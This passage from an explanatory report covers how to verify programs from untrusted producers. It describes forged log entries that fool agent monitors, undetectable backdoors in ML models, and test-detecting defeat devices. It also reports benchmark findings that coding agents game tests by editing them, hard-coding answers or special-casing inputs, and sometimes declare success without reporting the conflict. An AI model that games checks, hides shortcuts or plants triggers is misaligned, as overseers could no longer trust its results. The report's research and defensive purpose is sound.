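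A more specific rule flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. This reduced false alarms on ordinary banking runs from 11 in 25 to 6 in 25, and detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. Twenty-five runs is a very small sample, but in 700 ordinary banking runs by various models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms.

None of the logs recorded the time of each event, so rules with time limits could not be tested on them. Kekatos and colleagues tested one such rule, that data may leave only within 24 hours of consent, on a log they wrote themselves. The rule allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48. They propose that logs record twelve things about each event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the data, identifiers for the approval and the session,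 the state before and after, and how far the source can be trusted.

The replay also shows that a monitor may give little warning. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the five rules flagged something before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, they flagged only the harmful call, so a monitor could have stopped those attacks only by checking each call before it ran, not by reading the log afterwards.

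### Logs that the program can influence

In one STAC attack, the agent called four tools in turn: `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The monitor took the third call as an approval and raised no alarm. It therefore missed an attack, since every chain in STAC is one, though Kekatos and colleagues present this as an example of the rule working normally. A logged call to a tool with "confirm" in its name does not show that any person agreed.

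Agent-C may have a similar weakness. Some τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which records that the customer has agreed. Unless something else checks the customer's reply, an agent that misreads the conversation or calls the tool too early will satisfy the rule. Ferrando's principle is that a model's claim that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. In his incident-response example, separate code validates each approval, and the monitor ignores the model's claims.

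Outsiders can tamper with the record too. Kekatos and colleagues tested their payee rule by planting one line in the material the agent had read. The line was formatted like account data and named the attacker as a payee. The monitor then treated the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the 403 banking runs it had previously flagged.

The repaired rule counts a payee as known only if the name came back in answer to a lookup that the agent had made. With this change, the planted line had no effect in any run, though an attacker who controlled the account service could still get past the rule. On runs without a planted line, the old and repaired rules had the same detection rate and number of false alarms. Testing only on untampered logs would not show the benefit of the repair, so a trial of a monitor should include some forged entries.

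## Allowing for a producer who is trying to pass

An adversarial producer has more freedom than an outsider who attacks the monitor by forging a log entry, because the producer writes the program and can choose which inputs it gets wrong. Accidental faults often affect many inputs, or lie near boundaries that experienced testers know to try, but a deliberate fault can affect a single input that nobody else has any reason to try.

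### A fault on a single value

Suppose a sort function works perfectly unless the first number in the list is 8,212,774,930,145,236,071, in which case it returns the empty list. That number is a *hidden trigger*, an input that the producer has chosen to set off misbehaviour. If each test draws the first number at random from all 2⁶⁴ values that fit in 64 bits, the chance that a billion tests include the trigger is about

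$$\frac{10^9}{2^{64}} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-11}$$

or 5 in 100 billion. At a billion tests a second, the tester would need about 400 years for an even chance of finding it.

The zero-failure bound is still correct here. After a billion clean tests it puts the failure rate below 3 in a billion, and the true rate is far lower. But a low failure rate gives little protection against somebody who knows the trigger and can send it on purpose.

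Some checks can find a crude trigger, such as a specific input number that makes the program misbehave. If the program compares its input with that number one byte at a time, a coverage-guided fuzzer may find the number by matching successive bytes, and a coverage report would list the branch that no test took. A producer who expects these checks can write the condition so that a partial match reaches no new code and the report shows no separate branch. A high mutation score doesn't rule out a trigger either, because mutation testing assumes that the code is nearly correct.

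### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of its own customers' applications, but this misses wrong decisions on rare applications. The company could also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism controlled by a secret key. Anyone with the key could change an application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, and the model would approve it.

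Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable. They consider two levels of access for the bank:

- With *query access*, the bank can submit any applications it likes and see the decisions. If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored version whose models no efficient test can tell from honest ones. (A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions.)
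- With *full access*, the bank also sees the training data and the complete model, including all its internal numbers, or weights. For two specific kinds of neural network with one hidden layer, a backdoor can be undetectable even then. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data, a problem called sparse PCA.

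A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This definition covers any test that a bank could run on a large model.

Testing is very unlikely to expose the query-access backdoor. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even by reading the model. But someone who reads the model might see that it contains a backdoor, because this version isn't designed to hide the mechanism from readers. Full access can therefore be very valuable, even if it never reveals a triggering input.

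Goldwasser and colleagues are right that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a verifier who can only submit inputs cannot detect backdoors in classifiers. For a verifier who can read the model, their theorems cover only two special kinds of network, and they describe that part as a proof of concept. Most networks are trained by adjusting random initial weights over many rounds, and whether a backdoor hidden from such a verifier would survive that training was an open question. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the key in the lattice version gives no real advantage, because an outsider without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the network better than the key holder's do.

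Later papers extend the full-access result to more networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any training procedure, provided that the company then *obfuscates* the network, that is, rewrites it to hide its workings without changing its behaviour. A company could give a legitimate reason for obfuscating, such as protecting trade secrets. The proof needs a stronger assumption, that a powerful form of obfuscation exists, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the known methods far from practical.

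Bogdanov and colleagues study a class of deep networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. Their backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a quite different one that the network treats as almost the same. Honestly trained networks of this class also contain such pairs, but nobody can feasibly find one without the backdoor. The honest and backdoored networks are so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The trainer's advantage lies in knowing something about the network, so an inspector has almost nothing to find.

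The query-access argument also applies to programs that aren't classifiers. *Differential privacy* is a guarantee that a program's output reveals very little about any one person's record. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that a training service can pass every query-only audit of this guarantee and still reveal the whole dataset to anyone who has the key.

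### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the case came to cover about 590,000 vehicles in the United States. The vehicles met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

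Regulators test a car on rollers, which let its wheels turn while it stays in place. The car has to follow a fixed speed profile, which is public so that anyone can repeat the test fairly. One US profile simulates 11.04 miles of city driving in 1,877 seconds. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, took the engine software apart and found that it used these profiles as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software entered test mode if the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within wide limits. Ordinary starts met these conditions too.
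2. During the drive, it compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. For each known test, it stored the shortest and longest distance that a car on that test could have covered by then.
3. Once the car had strayed outside the limits for every stored test, the software switched to road mode, which changed the fuel injection and other settings that affect emissions.

The software also left test mode under some simpler conditions, such as a set time after the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough.

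Because the software started in test mode, it was very unlikely to mistake a test for a road trip, which could have made the car fail. If it mistook a road trip for a test, the car only ran cleanly for longer than Volkswagen wanted. General Motors had used an even simpler signal in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine software could switch to a richer fuel mixture when it was on. The richer mixture fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit.

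Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed Volkswagen's software, however many cars passed. Suspicion arose from measuring emissions on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits a 2014 analysis by researchers at West Virginia University, who worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). Volkswagen then made the software's test detection more elaborate while California's regulator was investigating the company. Software for the Passat, apparently released in December 2014, also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which doesn't need to be turned when a car is tested on rollers.

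### Selection without intent

Volkswagen's software took deliberate work over many years. A wrong program can also get through without any such effort if somebody tries many programs and keeps one that passes. Suppose that a wrong program has only a 0.001 chance of passing a verifier's tests, and a producer tries 1,000 wrong candidates whose results are independent. The chance that at least one passes is

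$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The producer may be entirely honest and believe that the candidate that passed is correct.

How much the pass is worth depends on how many correct candidates there were. Suppose that correct programs always pass and consider 10,000 candidates:

- If one in ten is correct, 1,000 correct programs pass, along with about nine wrong ones. A program that passed is correct with a probability of about 99%.
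- If only one in the whole batch is correct, it passes along with about ten wrong ones. A program that passed is correct with a probability of about 9%.

The tests are equally good in both cases, and a verifier who saw only the passing program could not tell which case it came from. Automated producers make this a practical problem because they may be able to make a thousand attempts with very little effort. Training an AI system to pass tests selects in a similar way, but it selects habits of writing programs rather than individual programs.

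A verifier who knows the number of attempts can often compensate with little extra effort. If a wrong program has a 10% chance of failing each random test, independently of the others, it passes 66 tests about once in 1,000 attempts and 110 tests about once in 100,000. For 1,000 such programs, the 44 extra tests reduce the chance that at least one passes from more than 60% to about 1%. But extra tests help only with faults that the tests can reach, so more tests of the same kind would not help against the trigger in the sort function.

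### How feedback wears out held-out tests

*Held-out tests* are tests that the producer doesn't see while building the program. This stops the producer from fitting the program to them, but each result the verifier reports reveals some information about the tests.

Suppose a program has to say whether a list is sorted, and the verifier runs 50 hidden tests, always in the same sequence. The producer first submits a program that always answers "yes". If the verifier reports which tests passed, the producer now knows all 50 expected answers. The producer then submits a program that ignores its input, counts how many times the verifier has called it, and returns the stored answer for that call. This program passes every test, although the producer has not seen any of the lists.

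Less detailed feedback would have protected the tests for longer:

| What the verifier reports | Submissions needed to pass all 50 tests this way |
|---|---|
| The result of each test | 2 |
| The number of tests passed | At most 51, by changing one answer at a time |
| Only whether every test passed | Up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ |

Tests also lose value as evidence when the producer is honest, though more slowly. A programmer hears that hidden test 17 failed, guesses the reason, changes the program and resubmits it. After a few rounds, the program fits test 17 much as if the test had been visible, and passing it is much weaker evidence about other inputs.

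If the verifier reports only a single pass or fail for the whole suite, *k* attempts raise the chance of a false pass by at most a factor of *k*. Until the first pass, every answer is "fail", so the producer could have written down all its submissions in advance, and the answers can't guide it towards the hidden tests. If every wrong program had at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of passing, the verifier could allow 1,000 attempts and keep the overall chance of a false pass to at most 1%. The factor-of-*k* limit doesn't hold if the verifier also explains why a program failed.

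Published scores can drift upwards for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 programs each guess at random on 100 hidden yes/no questions. Each should get about 50 right, but the best will probably get at least 66. On 100 new questions, that program would get about 50.

### Fresh tests and a separate place to run them

A verifier can remove most of the producer's advantage by drawing new tests at random after the producer has handed over the final version. The producer then gains nothing from stored answers or earlier attempts. The zero-failure bound applies even to an adversarial producer, because it does not depend on how the program was written. The test inputs must still resemble those in service, and the program must behave the same way under test as in service. Once the producer has seen the results, those tests no longer count as fresh.

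EPA adopted a version of this a week after its accusation. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told manufacturers that, in addition to the standard tests, the agency might test any car with driving cycles and conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use. Carmakers could no longer rely on a short list of known profiles. Defeat devices remained on the roads, though. ICCT (2019) summarises a study that found several likely ones in two Mercedes models, the C180 and C200.

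Fresh tests are of little use if the program can interfere with them. A program that can write to the verifier's files could replace the expected answers, and one that runs in the same process as the tests could tamper with the comparison. The verifier should therefore run the program separately, give it only the input, and compare the output somewhere the program can't reach. Restarting it from a clean state before each test prevents it from counting calls, and cutting off its network access prevents an outside server from controlling its behavior. The verifier should also check that the version put into service is the one that passed, for example by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the files.

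These precautions make the verdict an accurate record of what the program did in the test, but the program may still detect the test and behave differently elsewhere. Scientific American lists steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure among the signals that Volkswagen used, and ordinary software can check for unusual file names or a lack of real users. Elapsed time alone is sometimes enough. Contag and colleagues found that software in the Fiat 500X cleaned one of the exhaust filters less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. They consider this a defeat device, though Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars detected tests. The most reliable way around test detection is to record and check outputs from real use, much as the West Virginia researchers did with cars.

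The expected answers must also come from the specification or an independent implementation, because an adversarial producer who supplies both the program and its tests can easily make them agree.

### Reading the code

Inspecting the code is the main protection against hidden triggers in ordinary programs. Contag and colleagues wrote a tool that searched engine software for code comparing a car's progress with stored upper and lower limits. It flagged 406 of 926 versions as possibly containing a Volkswagen-style defeat device and was at least a hundred times faster than testing cars on rollers. In at least 247 of the flagged versions, the test detection influenced the settings for exhaust gas recirculation, which strongly affects nitrogen oxide emissions.

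But the researchers started from earlier work that described the device and relied on internal documents that circulated among car enthusiasts. Their tool looks for one pattern and would not find a simple timer, so they found the Fiat software by hand. Inspecting a program for a trick that nobody has seen before is much harder.

A verifier can reject suspicious code without proving that it is malicious. It can reject any program that it can't understand, or that contains an unexplained branch no test reaches. This gives up completeness, since some rejected programs will be correct, but it makes a trigger considerably harder to hide. Kalavasis and colleagues note that the most obvious backdoor, a password that the program looks for in its input, is easy to see in the code. A verifier who accepts obfuscated code can't count on seeing it.

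Trained models are difficult to read even when nobody has tried to hide anything, so Goldwasser and colleagues consider ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it:

- *Further training.* The verifier could train the model a little more and hope to disrupt the backdoor. This isn't reliable, because anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same outputs and that the usual training method, gradient descent, leaves completely unchanged.
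- *Added noise.* The verifier could run the model on several slightly altered copies of each input and average the results, so that a small change can no longer flip the decision. But a producer who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change, and more noise makes the model less accurate.
- *Control over training.* The company could prove that it followed the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The verifier must also supply or check the random numbers, because their full-access backdoors require tampering with nothing else.

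The last approach is the most convincing, but it requires the bank to know how the model should be trained, and a bank that hires the company for its expertise usually doesn't. Bell and colleagues show that such proofs are becoming feasible for simple models. Their method took 3 hours on a laptop to certify that a small model for recognising digits had differential privacy, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. It has to check fewer calculations than the fastest known comparable training method performs, but the cryptography still made the check take far longer than the training.

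### Checks that hold against any producer

For some tasks, the verifier doesn't need to trust the program, because it can check each output. The sorting check from the first section does this, and it works even if the program is full of triggers.

Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, is a less obvious example. The usual method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two matrices *A* and *B* with *n* rows and *n* columns each. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the result. Suppose a program returns *C* as the product *AB*.

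1. The verifier makes a column *r* of *n* entries and sets each to 0 or 1 by a coin toss.
2. It calculates *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), and separately *Cr*. Each of these three steps takes about *n*² multiplications.
3. If *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ, it rejects *C*. If they agree, it repeats the check with a new random column.

If *C* is correct, the two results always agree, so with exact arithmetic the check raises no false alarms. (Rounding errors make it necessary to allow a small difference.) For a small example with a wrong product, take

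$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of *C* should be 50. There are four possible random columns:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

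One round catches this error half the time, and it catches any wrong matrix at least half the time. Let *D* = *C* − *AB*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has some entry *d* that isn't zero. The check passes only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, including the one for the row that contains *d*. Once the coins have been tossed for every entry of *r* except the one that multiplies *d*, changing that last entry from 0 to 1 changes the row's result by *d*, so at most one of the two values can make the result zero. A wrong matrix therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

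Each round uses new coin tosses, so a wrong matrix survives 20 rounds with probability at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

which is just under one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the usual way of computing the product again.

This bound resembles the confidence statements from random testing, but its randomness comes from the verifier's coins, and it holds for every wrong matrix, including one that an expert designed to deceive. A producer gains little from repeated attempts, because the chance that any of 1,000 wrong matrices passes is less than 0.1% if each is checked with new coins.

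The verifier must toss the coins after the program has returned *C*. If the producer knows that *r* will be (1, 1), it can return

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}20&21\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row is wrong, but it still adds up to 41, so *Cr* is (41, 93) and the check passes. A producer who knew all 20 columns in advance could do the same, since a large matrix leaves room for errors that cancel in all of them. The check has the same weakness if its random number generator starts from the same seed every time, or if it reuses old columns after the producer has learned which outputs passed.

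Few tasks have a check like this, because it needs an exact rule relating the output to the input and a way to test that rule with much less work than redoing the task. Many tasks have no such rule. For example, nobody can write a formula that decides whether a summary of a contract is fair. Other tasks have a rule that is hard to test. If a program claims to have found the shortest route through 1,000 cities, the verifier can quickly confirm that the route visits every city and add up its length, but there is no known efficient method for confirming in every case that no shorter route exists.

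An output check also covers only the output. A program could sort a list of customers correctly and send a copy to a stranger, and every check of the sorted list would pass.

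## What coding agents do when tests are the target

Most programs have no output check like Freivalds's, so an AI *coding agent*, which can edit files and run commands, usually tries to pass a test suite. It writes code, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. Developers also train the models behind these agents by rewarding them when their programs pass. A model that earns the reward without doing the intended task is *reward hacking*. Several groups have tried to measure how often this happens, and the results depend heavily on what they count.

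### Visible tests of single features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhao who studied AI-written test suites) tests coding agents on building 30 programs. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel, with about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite in which each test exercises one feature. A held-out suite tests the features in combination. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check selecting rows, joining tables and grouping results separately, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. A task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests on average, and its reference solution passes them all.

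The main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 38 percentage points.

The agents included Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode running several other models. They passed nearly all the visible tests, so the visible scores hardly distinguished them. The held-out scores varied widely, and Claude Code's were roughly 43 to 48 points below its visible scores.

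Larger programs had larger gaps. At the 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to any one program. Size may also not be the cause, because agents had much less feedback relative to program size on the long tasks. Those tasks have about one visible test per 1,000 lines of reference code, while the short tasks have about ten.

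Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Zhao and colleagues measured strength with MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that is only a rough measure of programming ability.

More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An outer program used the visible tests to choose which version of the code each agent developed next. In one run on the C compiler task, Codex first wrote a genuine compiler, then a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers.

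| Program from the same run | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of stored answers, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The search selected the table because it had the higher visible score. A verifier who saw only that score would have preferred it too.

Giving the agents harder visible tests had mixed results. When the visible suite included tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. But that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth nine points, so the improvement is about three tests. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed.

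### What the gap counts

Zhao and colleagues' own examples suggest that a positive gap does not always mean the agent gamed the tests, although they define the gap as a measure of reward hacking and interpret any positive value that way. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping results could not find columns that came from a joined table. They describe this as a failure to connect the features, not deliberate hacking. When they classified the generated programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many more integration failures and missed edge cases.

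Their best counterexample is a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision. Its developers used a different suite of more than 900 test programs, so the compiler cannot have been built to game SpecBench's visible tests. It still passed 97.8% of those and only 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from tests with invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. A C compiler should reject these, but the developers' suite contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues present this as reward hacking under human guidance, but a simpler explanation seems to be that nobody had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid programs.

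The gap can also be too small. A compiler that doesn't work at all fails both suites and has a gap of zero.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data. The median gap was much larger in runs that an AI judge labelled as reward hacking. But the judge had seen the held-out scores, so the gap could have influenced its labels.

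SpecBench therefore measures false passes better than it measures intent. A verifier deciding whether to accept a program needs to know about false passes, since a database that cannot combine two features is unacceptable whatever the cause. Intent matters more for deciding what to do next. Adding tests of the connections between features may help an agent that failed to connect them, but an agent that stores test answers can store the answers to the new tests too.

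Researchers can measure exploitation directly by creating tasks where a shortcut leaves clear evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts in 89 programming tasks and automatically detects when an agent takes one. Another way is to create tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly, so that any pass is evidence of a shortcut.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and uses an AI model to alter their tests in two ways. A *one-off* change replaces one correct expected answer with a wrong one. A *conflicting* change keeps the correct test and adds a copy that expects a different answer, so an ordinary function cannot pass both.

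The agents could see and edit the tests but were instructed not to edit them. In the main experiments, they were also instructed to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. Any pass means that the agent changed the tests or wrote a program that violates the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. The agents' shortcuts ranged from editing the tests to writing code that detected the tests and behaved differently.

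Small changes to the agent's situation had large effects on some models:

| Change | Model | Conflicting tasks | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Contest | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Repository | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Repository | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | Repository | 54% | 9% |
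| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | Repository | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | Average of all models | Repository | 38% | 33% |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, which was impossible. When Zhong and colleagues removed the order to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time on the contest problems, so the contradiction does not explain the high rates. The option to ask for a human reduced cheating much more on the repository tasks with OpenAI's models, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Without that option, an agent that reported the problem had to keep going for a fixed number of turns, so part of GPT-5's 54% is probably because it had no accepted way to stop.

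Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents then completed fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, though agents could still write code that special-cased them.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on harder tasks but found less. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested newer models on 20 difficult repository tasks with no leaked solution to find. Nearly all the models still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems. These results are compatible because *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful shortcuts, and an agent that barely understands a codebase may struggle to cheat in it.

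Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave each model 120 impossible coding episodes and told it not to modify the test file. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120. It never modified the test file, but in those 103 episodes it rewrote its solution to satisfy the wrong test, and it clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of them. If the episodes were independent, zero out of 120 would put each Claude model's cheating rate on similar tasks below about 2.5%.

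In the same study, all three models also answered 200 written dilemmas about what they would do, and they rejected the shortcut every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers did not predict its behaviour.

An agent can also take a shortcut without hiding it. In *Truthgate* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B attempted 12 impossible tasks with instructions that did not forbid editing tests. In nine of them, it edited the contradictory test and declared success, but it mentioned the edit in its report every time. Anyone who read those reports would have known not to rely on the pass, but an automated check that recorded only "passed" would have missed the warning.

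### Three scores for the same model

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. In June it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The model's estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

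| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given, since the estimate is far beyond the range METR trusts |

A model's success rate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the five tasks it cheated on leaves three successes out of five, or 60%.

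These figures don't show how long a task the model could complete honestly, because nobody knows how it would have done on those five tasks without the shortcut. Counting the attempts as failures underestimates the model if it could have solved some of the tasks, but discarding them overestimates it if it cheated mainly where it was stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Closing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks would be more informative than any rule for scoring the old attempts.

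Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

A verifier judging a particular program has an easier choice than METR. The verifier should count a pass obtained by cheating as a failure, however capable the model is, because such a pass is no evidence that the program works.

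METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so visible, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more worrying behaviour. If future models appear to cheat much less, METR would want to know whether they really cheat less or have learned to avoid detection. Developers who train models not to cheat face the same question.

### Penalising shortcuts during training

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argues that a check used as a training reward has to meet three demands. It must be cheap enough to run at scale, reflect what the user really wants, and withstand a model that is learning to exploit it. Most checks meet only two. The Qwen Team tried four kinds of check on different tasks, and each had its own weaknesses:

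| Check | Task | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Fixing faults in repositories | Some tests did not match the task, and some agents looked up the published fix |
| AI judge that reads code and screenshots | Building web pages | It could not see what happened after a click, and models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code |
| Feedback from users | Everyday programming | 76.6% of replies after the first request were neutral, and only 3.5% were positive |
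| AI agent that inspects a whole program | Building software from a description | It sometimes repaired the program before judging it, or made excuses for failed tests |

Some of these problems had partial remedies. A judge that operated the web page in a browser did not reward longer code. Better instructions raised how often the inspecting agent chose the best of up to four programs, as measured by the programs' original test suites, from 57.9% to 67.4%. Adding still more rules reduced this to 59.6%.

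The most detailed experiment concerned test suites. The Qwen Team removed later versions of the code from the training tasks, since these could reveal the fix, and blocked network access where the task did not need it. Agents still retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of the runs, and those runs passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Runs in which the agent tampered with the tests passed less often than average, perhaps because agents tended to try this when they were already failing.

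The team then trained a model with a monitor that reviewed each run's commands, files and network access, and penalised suspicious behaviour. An AI reviewer regularly searched recent runs for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table compares this model with one trained without the monitor, using averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Share of tasks | Without monitor | With monitor |
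|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A verifier who looked only at total passes would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer tasks honestly.

The monitor that penalised shortcuts during training also counted them in the results, so a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts would appear to do as well as one that had stopped taking them. The fall in total passes is reassuring, because hidden shortcuts would still have passed the tests. But it does not rule out some concealment, and other monitors have missed a lot of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to identify cheating in recorded runs, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. In one case they missed,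 the agent had justified the wrong behaviour as compatibility with older versions. Counting shortcuts with a monitor that was not used in training would have made the Qwen result much more convincing.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward will stay effective as models improve, and developers must keep improving the checks alongside the models. Its experiments fit this conclusion but cover one family of models and a limited period of training.

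### Training models to write harder tests

One way to improve the checks is to train models to write better tests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, use two numbers to describe tests that a model writes. Let *C*\* be a program known to be correct and *C* a wrong one. For a randomly chosen test,

$$\alpha = \Pr[C^* \text{ fails}], \qquad \delta(C) = \Pr[C^* \text{ passes and } C \text{ fails}]$$

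The *soundness error* α is the share of tests that reject the correct program. The *counterexample rate* δ(*C*) is the share that correctly expose the wrong one. ("Sound" here describes a single test with a right expected answer, not a whole check.)

The faulty quicksort loses repeated numbers. A test that expects [1, 2, 3] from [3, 1, 2] is sound but does not expose the fault, while one that expects [1, 2, 2] from [2, 2, 1] is sound and does expose it. A test that expects [1, 2] from [2, 2, 1] is unsound, and would reject a correct sort and accept the faulty one.

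A model can get a very low soundness error by writing only trivial tests, so Xu and colleagues train it in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a test that the correct program passes, unless it copied the test from the problem description.
2. Once about three-quarters of its tests are sound, it earns a reward only if the correct program passes and a particular wrong program fails. The wrong programs come from the model's own recent attempts.

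Starting with stage 2 worked badly because a weak model almost never wrote a test that earned the reward.

After training, the model writes several candidate programs for a problem, writes a test for each, and runs every program on all the tests. It selects the program that passes the most. Suppose there are *N* candidates, at least one of them correct, and *K* independent tests. Let δ be the smallest counterexample rate for any wrong candidate. If δ is greater than α, the chance of selecting a wrong program is at most

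$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

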